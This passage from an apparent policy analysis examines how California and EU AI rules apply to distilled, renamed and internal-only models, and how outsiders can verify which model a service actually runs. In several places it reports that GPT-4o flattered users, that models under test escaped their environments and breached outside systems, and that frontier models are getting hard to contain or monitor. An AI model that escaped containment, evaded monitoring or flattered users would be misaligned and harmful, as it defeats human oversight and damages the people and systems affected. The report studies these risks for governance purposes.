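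Google has disclosed in a single line what some other models were derived from, as in the card for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Google DeepMind (2026) likewise states that Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model for controlling robots, is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, and refers readers to that model's card for details of the architecture and training data. A similar line in Carbon's announcement would have settled what Carbon was derived from.

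Google's index also shows that cards and models do not match one to one, since a single card covers four Gemini 3.8 audio models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says that Google may revise a card after publication "as the model is improved or revised", so readers need a copy saved on launch day to see what Google had disclosed by then.

### Changes under an unchanged name

In late April 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o, which turned out to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew it within days and changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, for the version that remained in use. The name GPT-4o had covered at least three products in a short time: the old version, the new version, and the old version with the same weights but a new system prompt.

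Users could notice the flattery, but they could not tell from the name that the model had changed. OpenAI said in May 2025 that its pre-release tests had looked good but that none of them had measured sycophancy, so even a complete report of those tests would not have shown the problem. Outside evaluators who tested a dated snapshot would have seen no change, while those who tested through ChatGPT might have published results for a version that was gone a week later.

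In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI compared its new models with the latest versions of older ones, and warned that the older models' scores might therefore differ slightly from those published at launch.

The GPT-5.1 addendum shows why the exact version matters. OpenAI compared GPT-5.1 Instant with two earlier versions of GPT-5 Instant, labelled aug15 and oct3. The new model did better than aug15 on every test of disallowed content, but slightly worse than oct3 on sexual content, violent content, mental health and emotional reliance. If OpenAI had called the earlier model only "GPT-5 Instant", readers could not have known whether safety had improved or declined.

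### When a change requires a new report

California requires developers to publish a transparency report for any new frontier model and for a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", a phrase that appears in both Goodwin's quotation of the law and the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The law gives no figure for "substantially", but large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Each large developer therefore sets its own criteria, and the state can hold it to them. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework, so they have no further explanation of the phrase.

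Suppose the invented company starts selling Update in October under the name Student. The clause applies only if Student was already a frontier model. On the narrow reading of California's definition, neither Student nor Update is one, so the company doesn't have to issue a report, however much the model has improved. On the broad reading, Student is a frontier model, and the company has to decide whether Update is a substantial modification. A sensible test is whether the May report would mislead someone who relied on it for Update. It probably would, because it predates the gain in coding.

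The clause might also cover Student as a modified version of Teacher. Teacher is a frontier model on either reading, so a modified version of it would need a report even if that version's own compute were below the threshold. A pruned copy of Teacher is clearly a modified version, but Student is not, because it started from fresh weights. Selling Student as "Teacher Mini" would make the argument sound better, but it wouldn't change how Student was made.

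The EU's Code of Practice is more detailed. A company that has signed it must update its report to the AI Office when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks has been materially weakened. Those grounds can include further training, new tools, more computing at the time of use, and changes in how the model is built into products. If the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before the changed model goes on the market. The updated report must include a version number, a date and a log of what changed and why.

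If Teacher's text stayed private, the EU presumes that Student has systemic risk, and a company that had signed the Code would have to apply this rule. Update is legally the same model as Student, so the company would revise Student's report rather than write a new one. It would have to do so before October if the coding gain materially weakened its earlier case on hacking. The AI Office would then have a dated record of the change, but customers might not, because the full report goes to the regulator.

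Now suppose the company sells Student under a new name without changing its weights or safeguards. Neither rule requires new tests. California's clause applies only to new or modified models, and renaming a model doesn't make it either one. The Code normally requires an updated report every six months for a company's most capable models on the market, unless the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. The company would still have to correct its EU documentation, which should list the public names of the versions it covers. Otherwise, a customer who searched for the new name would find no safety report and might think the model was untested.

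California defines a frontier model by how a developer trained it, so its hardest case is a developer lifting safeguards without changing the weights, as Anthropic does for Mythos. Removing a separate classifier arguably changes the product but not the model, yet it may change the danger to the public more than months of training would.

| Change | California | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
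| Update sold under a new name | New report if Student counts as a frontier model and the change is substantial | Revised report before sale if the gain weakens the case on risk |
| Update sold under Student's name | Same | Same |
| Student renamed, nothing else changed | No new report | No new assessment, but corrected documentation |
| Student's safeguards lifted for some customers | Unclear | Revised report if the change weakens the case on risk |

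The first two rows are identical because neither rule depends on the name, so a company can't avoid a report by keeping an old name. But enforcement depends on someone noticing the change, and outsiders are much more likely to notice a new name than new weights under an old one.

### Weights, snapshots, systems and families

A duty can apply to a set of weights, an identified snapshot, a deployed system or a whole family of models. A rule about weights covers them wherever they are, including those of unfinished checkpoints and unreleased models. A snapshot is narrower in practice because it is one version that the developer has fixed and given an identifier that a report can cite. A deployed system is what the customer uses, including its router, classifiers, system prompt and tools.

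| Unit | Best suited to | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Protection against theft and tampering | Safeguards and tools outside the model |
| Snapshot | Tests of ability, published results | Combinations of models, and changes to prompts or classifiers |
| Deployed system | Tests of safeguards, incident reports | Models that nobody outside the company uses |
| Family | Notification, shared documentation, records of lineage | Differences between members |

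**Weights** are a good unit for security duties because a thief who copies them gets the model without its safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 therefore need equal protection, although Fable is much safer to sell. Teacher and retired models need protection too. But if the law required a full risk assessment for every set of weights, a developer would have to assess thousands of checkpoints from a single training run, almost all of which nobody will ever use.

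**Snapshots** suit capability tests because a result is repeatable only if the model stays fixed. If a developer published an identifier with each result, readers could distinguish Student in May from Update in October. But snapshot rules would not have covered the change to GPT-4o's system prompt, and they treat Fable and Mythos as one model. They can also lead to many reports if a company updates its models every few weeks, unless minor updates can rely on an earlier assessment.

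**Deployed systems** are the right unit for misuse, since an attacker who has not stolen the weights has to get past the safeguards. An accident investigator also needs to know which model the router chose, what instructions it had and whether a classifier intervened. But systems change constantly. OpenAI's router kept learning after launch, so a company that had to report every change would be filing continually. A duty to keep dated records of the system, and to report only after material changes, would be more practical. System-level rules also don't cover Teacher at all, because it has no customers.

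**Families** save paperwork because one notification could cover Teacher, Student and Update. They are also a natural place to record which model taught which. But a family is a poor unit for test results. In the GPT-5 family, accuracy on SimpleQA ranged from 11% to 55%, and a single figure for the family would have described none of its members. Companies also decide what to sell as a family. Google put Argon, Carbon, Neon and Hydrogen under the name Gemini 4 without having to show that they shared any training.

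Using different units for different duties works only if the records are linked. Suppose an agent running on Update causes an accident in November, and the company reports it under the product's name, "Student". If the system's log includes the snapshot's identifier, the regulator can find the October tests rather than the May ones. If the family record shows that Update came from Student and that Teacher wrote part of Student's training text, the regulator can also check the other two models for the same fault. With only the name "Student", the regulator could do neither reliably.

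## Release dates and teachers that are never released

Teacher is never released, so duties that start when a company releases a model never apply to it, even though it is the largest model in the family and the best at biology. Other duties start earlier, when a company plans a training run or first uses a model in-house. California's duties for in-house use clearly apply to Teacher if the company is large enough, but lawyers disagree about whether the EU's duties do.

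### What starts each duty

In the EU, the first duty can fall due before training begins. A provider that estimates in advance that training will use more than 10^25 FLOP has two weeks to notify the European Commission. The notification must give the estimate to two significant digits and explain how the provider calculated it.

Suppose the invented company had planned to sell Teacher and trained it at a steady pace over 90 days. Teacher's 3 × 10^26 FLOP is 30 times the European threshold, so the run passed it on the third day and California's threshold on the thirtieth. The European notification was due sooner because the company knew the total from its plan.

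For Student, the date depends on how the company planned its synthetic text. Generating the text took 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If the company did this before training, Student passed the European threshold two thirds of the way through its own run. If the company had fixed the amount of text in advance, it would have known before the run began that Student would pass the threshold. If it kept generating text during training, it might have found out only partway through, and its two weeks would have started then.

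| Moment | EU AI Act, above 10^25 FLOP | California, above 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the run | Estimate compute and notify within two weeks if the total will pass the threshold | No report on the model |
| Start of pre-training | Continuous risk assessment and security, if the Act covers the model | No report on the model |
| Use inside the company | Disputed | Large developers assess the risks and send the state summaries |
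| Preview for customers | Usually counts as placing on the market | Transparency report |
| General release | Places the model on the market if no preview did | Transparency report, if not already published |
| Later updates | Continued assessment and current documentation | New report if the change is substantial |

Under EU law, a preview can start the duties that many people associate with a launch. A company places a model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use in the Union in the course of business, even free of charge. The Commission's examples include access through an API and a copy on a customer's own servers, with no exception for versions labelled "preview" or "experimental". If any of the cybersecurity defenders who had Gemini 4 Carbon before its general release used it in the Union, the earlier date is probably the one that counts.

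Giving outside evaluators access to a model for a week of tests looks less like supplying a product, but the Commission decides such cases individually. California also requires a developer to publish its transparency report by the time it previews a model. If the report were due only at full release, a developer could have paying customers for weeks before anyone outside could read about the model's risks.

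### Models from before August 2025

The EU's transition rules depend on when a company placed a model on the market rather than when it trained the model. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, providers of models on the market by 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. They need not retrain these models or make them unlearn material where that is impossible or disproportionately hard, but they must disclose and justify not doing so.

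Companies that were training or planning a systemic-risk model for later sale got no such extension. The Commission expected them to notify it within two weeks of 2 August 2025, though it could not fine anyone until a year later.

These dates can require a student to comply with the rules before its teacher. Suppose a company began selling a large model in June 2025, distilled it into a student with fresh weights, and began selling the student in June 2026. If the two count as separate models, the student has to comply from its first day on sale, while the teacher has another 14 months. The extension covers only models that were already on the market by August 2025, so a teacher that had been trained by then but never sold would have to comply immediately if the company started selling it in 2026.

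### In-house use in California and Illinois

California's law requires large frontier developers to set out how they assess and manage catastrophic risk "resulting from the internal use of" their frontier models, as quoted in Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025). Training Teacher took more than 10^26 operations, so the law counts it as a frontier model whether or not the company sells it. If the company counts as a large developer, it has to assess the catastrophic risk from using Teacher internally and send the state summaries of those assessments.

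California requires a public transparency report only when a company makes a model available to outsiders, so it does not require one for Teacher. The state's emergency office could therefore regularly receive summaries about a model that the company's customers have never heard of.

California and the EU can cover different models in this family. On the narrow reading of California's definition, Teacher is a frontier model and Student is not. In the EU, Student is presumed to have systemic risk if Teacher's text stayed private, while Teacher may be outside the Act. A company that operates in both places would have duties for both models, but neither regulator would be sure to see both.

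Illinois's law explicitly covers development, according to *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (Huxiu, 2026), a commentary on unreleased models by the legal writer Zhang Ying. Zhang adds that the main public disclosures in Illinois and California still depend on deployment. Regulators learn about earlier stages indirectly, through California's quarterly summaries of in-house risk and Illinois's yearly outside audits. An auditor checking whether a company followed its own framework could ask whether it ever assessed Teacher, but the Illinois audits do not begin until 2028.

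### Whether the EU's research exemption covers Teacher

Teacher is arguably outside the AI Act because the Act's duties fall on providers, meaning companies that place a general-purpose model on the market, and the company has never supplied Teacher to anyone. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes research models that are not yet on the market. Article 2(8), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), excludes research, testing and development of models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service".

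Zhang thinks these provisions leave real room to argue that the duties do not apply to an unreleased model. Zhang says legislators had finished products in mind and did not foresee that a model still in development could act on its own and cause harm. Gianmarco Gori, a law researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, also describes the Act as product legislation. Gori told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that there is no clear consensus on how the regulator's powers apply to models still in testing.

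A separate exemption, in Article 2(6), covers models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. It is unlikely to help the company, which used Teacher to write training text for a product it meant to sell. Apollo Research reads the exemption narrowly because the Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product.

The Commission told Soares that providers must assess and reduce a model's systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This lifecycle determines how long the duties last for a model that the Act covers, but not whether the Act covers a model. If the duties applied to every large model, they would have covered Teacher before it was finished. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, also separates duration from coverage and regards coverage of in-house models as open.

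The European Commission's documents give mixed evidence on whether it matters that a company intends to market a model. Its guidelines on the transition describe companies that train a model "with a view to placing" it on the market, which suggests that intention matters. But *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, a short set of answers for companies, tells providers to notify when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, without mentioning sale.

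Relying on intention would also cause practical problems. If the company decided in June to sell Teacher, duties it thought did not apply in January would turn out to have applied since pre-training. A company could postpone its duties by making no firm plans to sell.

The Commission treats a model as placed on the market if a company relies on it in-house for work that is "essential for providing a product or service to third parties" or that affects the rights of people in the Union. The law firm Weil accordingly tells clients in *Are you a GPAI model provider* that the Act generally does not apply to purely internal models, except in these two cases.

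Teacher was essential for making Student, but it may not be essential for providing it. If the company deleted Teacher, Student could still answer customers. Critics could reply that providing a product includes making it, and that Student would not exist without Teacher's text. The narrower reading fits the ordinary meaning of "providing" better. On the broader reading, almost any research model that helped to build a product would count as being on the market, and little of the research exemption would remain.

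Apollo Research also argues that the Act can cover models used in-house. The Act treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service, which includes supplying the system for the provider's own use in the Union. Developers rarely use a model on its own in-house; they connect it to tools, files and permissions, which makes it part of a system. On this view, the exemption in Article 2(8) covers only the period before any deployment, inside or outside the company.

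This works well for a coding agent that staff use in an office in Dublin or Paris. It works less well if the company runs Teacher only in the United States, and Pistillo notes that the meaning of "in the Union" is unclear. Apollo Research also cites a rule on AI systems whose output is used in the Union. But customers in Europe receive Student's output, which Teacher's text affects only through Student's weights.

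A regulator could argue that the company placed Teacher's lineage on the market when it started selling Student in May. The argument is strong for a pruned student, which contains Teacher's weights and is legally the same model when the same company develops it. For a student with fresh weights, the argument depends on treating the whole family as one model, and it is more convincing to treat them as separate models. The Act's preamble lists models that train other models among the sources of systemic risk. That gives regulators a good reason to look at Teacher, but it does not mean Teacher has been placed on the market.

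Small changes in how the company uses Teacher could therefore change its status:

| What the company does with Teacher | Likely position under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|
| Stores it after training | Outside |
| Generates Student's training text in the United States | Disputed, probably outside |
| Uses it to check every answer before Student's customers see it | Covered if the service depends on it |
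| Gives it to staff in an EU office as a coding agent | Covered, on Apollo Research's reading |
| Uses it to screen job applicants in the EU | Covered, because it affects their rights |
| Prunes a copy and sells that copy in the EU | Covered as the same model |

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that an in-house model is outside the Act. This is sensible because a company may use one model in several of these ways at once and add new uses without asking its lawyers.

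The AI Office may learn something about Teacher even if the Act does not cover it. A company that signed the Code of Practice must describe in its report on a covered model how it plans to develop that model over the next six months, including any use of other models. If the company already planned in May to use Teacher to train Update, Student's report would have to mention this in outline, but would not have to include test results for Teacher.

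### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

In summer 2026, OpenAI models under test breached Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model under test broke into the systems of three outside organisations. These breaches made the exemption a practical problem. According to OpenAI's technical report, quoted by Andrš, an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". Neither Teacher nor this model had customers, but only this model had affected systems outside its company.

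The Commission first used its new powers in late August, when it sent more than 30 providers requests for information about security, outside testing and monitoring after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October it turned to the two companies' incidents. The companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

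According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It asked, too, about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

No formal investigation had begun by 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could open that month or in January. A spokesperson for the Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

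The legal dispute, which Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised at the start, is whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Lawyers who doubt that it does cite the research exemption. The Commission could answer that Article 2(8) does not protect "testing in real world conditions", and that an attack on a real company had real effects. But that phrase more naturally describes a trial a developer sets up on purpose, and these models were supposed to stay in a closed environment.

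People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission also appears to consider at least some test incidents reportable. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report about an incident in May, when models escaped their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software.

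A case against either company might still leave Teacher's status open. The Commission could base the case on models that the company already sold, or on poor security throughout the company, and never decide whether an internal-only model triggers duties of its own. A ruling about models that attacked outsiders would also do little to settle the status of one that writes training text inside the company.

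The Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but these remedies would not work on Teacher because it is not on the market. The Commission's powers to get access for evaluation, require safeguards and fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover would be more useful. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut one model down and moved to another. Pandit suggested safeguards such as limits on internet access until a company has fixed the problem.

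### How far in-house models run ahead

For years, developers have used their models in-house before selling them. Pistillo cites OpenAI's account that GPT-4 was available inside the company for six months before its release. Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during late training, with growing use, and made substantial use of versions of Opus 4.7 before launch. All of these models eventually went on sale, so applying the rules from the release date would have covered them, though late.

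Other models stay restricted or never go on sale. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. On 24 November, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than their public ones, which had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed their companies could release these models safely. Anthropic responded that keeping a model in-house does not make it safe.

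Anthropic's unreleased November model scores seven points higher than Fable 5.2 on the company's version of the capability index. If that version rises at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured, the gap is roughly six months of progress. One company's lead at one moment may not be typical, and the score can't be used to tell whether the unreleased model is six months ahead at hacking or biology.

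### Assessing the teacher early or the student late

If a law required a full assessment of Teacher before its first use inside the company, the assessment would come in January, when Teacher's knowledge of biology already makes it worth stealing. The company could also learn whether Teacher tries to get around its controls before giving it access to code and internal networks. It could discover faults in Teacher before training Student on text that might pass them on.

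The requirement would delay Student's release and make the company test a model that earns nothing directly. If the assessment took six weeks and the company generated no text in the meantime, Student might go on sale in mid-June instead of May. A strict rule would also multiply the work for a developer that gives its staff a new snapshot every few days, as Anthropic may have done with Opus 4.6. The law could require a full assessment of the first snapshot that staff use, and another only after a material gain in ability.

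Even a full assessment in January would come too late for some risks. The breaches in summer 2026 happened during testing, before the models were ready for ordinary use. Zhang cites outside experts who found that OpenAI staff had seen models communicating in unexpected ways in May and June but let training continue. Catching such problems requires secure test environments and monitoring during training, whatever date the law sets for the full assessment.

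An assessment at Student's release costs less and covers the model that customers actually get. It can catch weakened refusals, gaps in the product's safeguards and skills that Student gained after distillation, which no one could have tested in January. But it would leave Teacher in use for four months with no required assessment, and afterwards too if the assessment covered only Student. It also creates a bad incentive, because a company would have to assess a safer model that it sold but not a Teacher that it found too dangerous to sell.

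The two assessments overlap, so doing both would take less than twice the work of doing one. Once the company has properly assessed Teacher, it can use the results as a reference for Student in biology, where Student is weaker, and spend the time in May on refusals and safeguards. Update would still need its own hacking tests in October.

First use inside a company is harder to define, because the definition must prevent developers from describing months of ordinary work as testing. A workable definition could name particular events: staff outside the development team start using the model, the company connects it to live internal systems, or its outputs go into another model's training. Teacher reached the last of these when the company began using it to generate text for Student. Generating that text should leave dated files and a record of the compute used, which an inspector could check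 without relying on the company's account of Teacher's purpose.

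## Checking which model is which

An inspector with access to the invented company's files could tell Teacher, Student and Update apart. Customers, rivals and researchers usually can't, because they have only a product name and the model's text. They may want to know whether the model on sale is the one the developer tested, whether it contains another company's weights, or whether it learned from another model's outputs. Public evidence has settled some disputes about weights, but evidence about whether a model learned from another's outputs is much weaker.

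### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick as a downloadable model. Meta advertised a score of 1417 on the LMArena leaderboard, but its announcement credited the score to "an experimental chat version". Willison's *Initial impressions of Llama 4* first reported that Maverick was in second place, just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, then added a correction saying that the entry was not the model Meta had released.

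LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons between the experimental version and its rivals. According to The Decoder (2025), the comparisons showed that the experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". However, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the leaderboard's rules did not specifically forbid customized versions. Meta had also put "Experimental" in the entry's name, and it replied that it was experimenting with all sorts of versions.

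LMArena then tested the released version. It came 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, and ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A regulator that used the original score as evidence of Maverick's capability would have been judging a model that nobody could download. LMArena could correct the ranking because Meta had published the weights. If Meta had sold Maverick only as an online service, outsiders would have had to rely on the company to tell them which version they were testing.

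Maverick also had a teacher much like the invented one. Meta distilled it from Llama 4 Behemoth, which had 288 billion active parameters and 2 trillion in total. Meta called Behemoth its most powerful model yet and was still training it when Maverick came out. Outsiders could download and test Maverick, but they knew only what Meta had told them about Behemoth.

### Whether a service delivers the model it names

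Many companies sell access to models they did not develop. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) checked 31 such services for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. It compared each service's answers with answers from the weights Meta released, using a statistical test of whether the two sets could have come from the same source. At 11 of the 31 services, the answers differed from those of Meta's weights.

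A difference like this does not prove that the service swapped the model. The service may have compressed the weights to save money, fine-tuned them, or used the wrong settings. Moonshot investigated complaints about odd benchmark scores for its Kimi models and traced many to misused decoding parameters, which control how a model picks each token. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that differences between Moonshot's own service and other companies' were widespread. Moonshot published a set of tests that customers can use to check a service, but a full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each.

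Resold access to closed models is less reliable. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developer does not offer them. It found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers. The researchers tested eight models at each of three services by sending a fixed set of questions and comparing the answers with a database of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. At two services, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled a 9-billion-parameter version of GLM-4.

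Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on six services of their own, whose models they knew. It wrongly flagged an honest service 3% of the time and missed a substitution 5% of the time. They describe a match as support for a model's identity, not proof. The method may also have confused closely related models. In four of the 11 mismatches, the answers matched a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, and a reseller has little reason to give customers a better model than they paid for.

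Even a correctly identified model may perform differently from one service to another. All three services passed the identity test for Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet their accuracy on a medical exam was about 37%, compared with 84% through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. Whatever it was, Google's published results would have been a poor guide to the performance those services' customers were getting.

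Newer audits try to allow for honest differences in settings. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, covers services that send only some requests to a cheaper model. The auditor runs the advertised model locally and calculates how unlikely that model would be to produce each of the service's answers. The auditor then adjusts for changes that affect all answers alike, such as a different temperature, and counts the answers that still look very unusual. The false alarm rate was never above 7% across 26 honest services. The table shows how often an audit of 200 ordinary requests detected a service that replaced Qwen3.8-27B with another model for one request in ten.

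| Substitute for Qwen3.8-27B | Audits that detected it |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts relative | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0% |

For the swap in the last row, doubling the number of requests left detection at 0%, and when the service replaced one request in four, the audit detected the swap only 7% of the time. Serving Student to customers who had paid for Update would be a swap of this kind, because the two are successive releases of the same size. The audit also requires the advertised model's weights, which the invented company has not published.

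Other methods need only a trusted service for comparison. *KBF* (2026) uses questions near the limits of a model's knowledge, where models tend to differ. It detected all 155 substitutions in a test of 16 commercial services and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. *AgentProv* (2026) compares how models choose between software tools, because the hidden instructions that services add can cause text-based tests to flag honest companies. It distinguished the models in all 630 pairs tested.

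But these methods can't check the official service, because they use it as the reference. If the invented company began answering "Student" requests with Update, the reference would change too. A researcher who had saved Student's answers in May could show in October that something had changed, but not whether it was the weights, the system prompt or the settings. Finding out would take access that outsiders lack. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that many existing techniques depend on seeing inside the model while it runs, or on the provider's cooperation.

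### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

On 19 March 2026 Cursor, which makes a programming tool, launched a coding model called Composer 2. Its announcement did not mention that the model was based on Kimi K2.5, whose weights Moonshot had published. According to VentureBeat, an outside developer found out within hours by routing the tool's traffic through a debugging program and reading the model's identifier.

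Cursor quickly confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's Kimi. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that co-founder Aman Sanger conceded the launch post should have named Kimi. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said the company used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a hosting service, under an authorized commercial partnership. The dispute was therefore about disclosure rather than unauthorized use.

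Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the model's full lineage. Cursor compared several base models and chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Cursor then continued pre-training the model on a large dataset made up mostly of code and applied reinforcement learning to programming tasks. Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May and said the new model started from the same Kimi checkpoint.

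The fact that Composer 2 was built on Kimi does not settle who owes the duties for it. In a post reproduced by Dataconomy, Lee Robinson of Cursor said that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base. Cursor's training would then have used about three times as much compute as Kimi's, or nine times the one-third threshold at which the European Commission treats a modifier as a provider. For Composer 2.5, *Model Drop* (Handy AI, 2026) puts Cursor's share at 85%, or nearly six times the base's. Both shares come from Cursor itself. A leftover identifier revealed the base model, but not how much training Cursor had added.

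### Accusations of copied weights

A dispute in South Korea shows how a developer can answer a false accusation. On 1 January 2026 Ko Seok-hyun, head of the start-up Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage's Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from China's Zhipu AI. Upstage was competing in a government programme that required models trained from scratch. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko cited a 96.8% similarity between some of the two models' LayerNorm parameters, which keep the numbers passing through a network within a steady range.

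The figure sounds damning, but it is weak evidence. Ko used cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. LayerNorm parameters are mostly positive and often cluster around a common value, and any two lists like that score highly. For two unrelated lists with the same relative spread:

> cosine similarity ≈ 1 / (1 + r²)

Here r is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If r is 0.18, two unrelated lists still have a similarity of about 0.97. A better test would subtract the mean first, or use the much larger sets of weights that hold most of what a model has learned.

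Upstage responded the next day by showing its training logs, checkpoints and experimental data at a public session in Seoul, KoreaTechDesk reports. Ko then apologized for causing unnecessary confusion, according to Digital Today. Upstage also explained that its published code reused parts of an open-source codebase, as the licence allowed, and corrected the notice crediting the source (Digital Today). Such reuse is common and does not imply that the models share weights.

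A similar accusation against Huawei in July 2025 ended less clearly. An anonymous author reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the attention parameters of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B, and pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's code (Zhang, 2025). Huawei's laboratory replied that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", as quoted in The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder notes that an archived copy survives. The correlation is hard to interpret without knowing how similar independently trained models usually are. Huawei's denial is also weak evidence without the training record, which Upstage was able to produce in its own case, ending that dispute within days.

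### Detecting a teacher from its student

Comparing weights can't identify the teacher of a student that started from fresh ones. Rawat, Chen and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, looked for traces of the teacher in the student's behaviour instead. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026), they compare the suspect model with a reference, usually an earlier model from the same family. For each candidate teacher, they calculate:

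> score = average log-probability per token of the teacher's answers under the suspect − the same average under the reference
>
> margin = highest score − second-highest score

Suppose the suspect gives candidate A's answers an average log-probability of −0.50 per token and the reference gives them −0.80. A's score is the difference, 0.30. If the figures for B are −0.70 and −0.75, B scores 0.05 and the margin between the candidates is 0.25. A large margin suggests that the suspect learned from A after the suspect diverged from the reference. The reference is necessary because some teachers' answers are easy for any model to predict.

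When Rawat and colleagues knew that the real teacher was among the candidates, the method nearly always found it. It picked the right teacher for all 19 students they had trained themselves, and for seven public models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Deciding whether any of the candidates was a model's teacher was much harder. They set a threshold of 0.067 for the margin, which gave the right answer in 65 of 76 controlled cases (85.5%). The same threshold was right in 15 of 28 cases with real-world models (53.6%). The true teacher was among the candidates in half of those 28 cases, so always answering "distilled" would have been right 14 times.

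The threshold doesn't transfer because the signal's strength depends heavily on the teacher. When Rawat and colleagues reset the threshold using other students of R1, accuracy on the real-world models rose to 93%. When they tested it on teachers that weren't used to set it, accuracy in the controlled cases was only 60.5%. In that test they detected 13 of 19 real teachers, but named a false teacher in five of 19 cases where the real one was missing from the list. At those rates, a regulator that screened 100 models, ten of which had a covered teacher, would identify about seven correctly and wrongly accuse about 24 others. The samples are small, but a legal duty can't rest on a test with an error rate close to that.

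The method identified none of the real-world students correctly when it had only R1's final answers and not its reasoning traces. Many commercial models hide their reasoning, which makes them hard to test as candidate teachers. Unusual instructions in the training data also cut accuracy for one teacher from 100% to 50%.

The method identified the right teacher even when the student had trained on only 32 of that teacher's answers. A match therefore does not show whether the teacher supplied a few examples or most of the training text. A legal test based on the teacher's share of the training text or the cost of distillation would need that information.

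For the invented family, the biggest obstacle is that Teacher has never been on sale. An outsider has no answers from Teacher to test, so they can't include Teacher in the list of candidates. The outsider would also need the probabilities that Student assigns to text, which many commercial services don't provide.

Rawat and colleagues report that Alibaba's QwQ-32B, released in March 2025, appears to have learned from DeepSeek-R1, released that January. They call this finding preliminary because their tests assume a single teacher used at the last stage of training, and because the candidate models may have learned from one another. A strong match is a good reason for a regulator to ask for training records, which the regulator should then use to decide whether the developer owes anything.

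### Distillation without the teacher's consent

A company may also distill a rival's model without permission. *Adversarial Distillation*, published in June 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, collects the allegations American developers have made against Chinese ones. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The researcher Nathan Lambert estimates that these amount to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. OpenAI has also named Chinese companies. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at extracting a model's reasoning, but did not say who was behind it.

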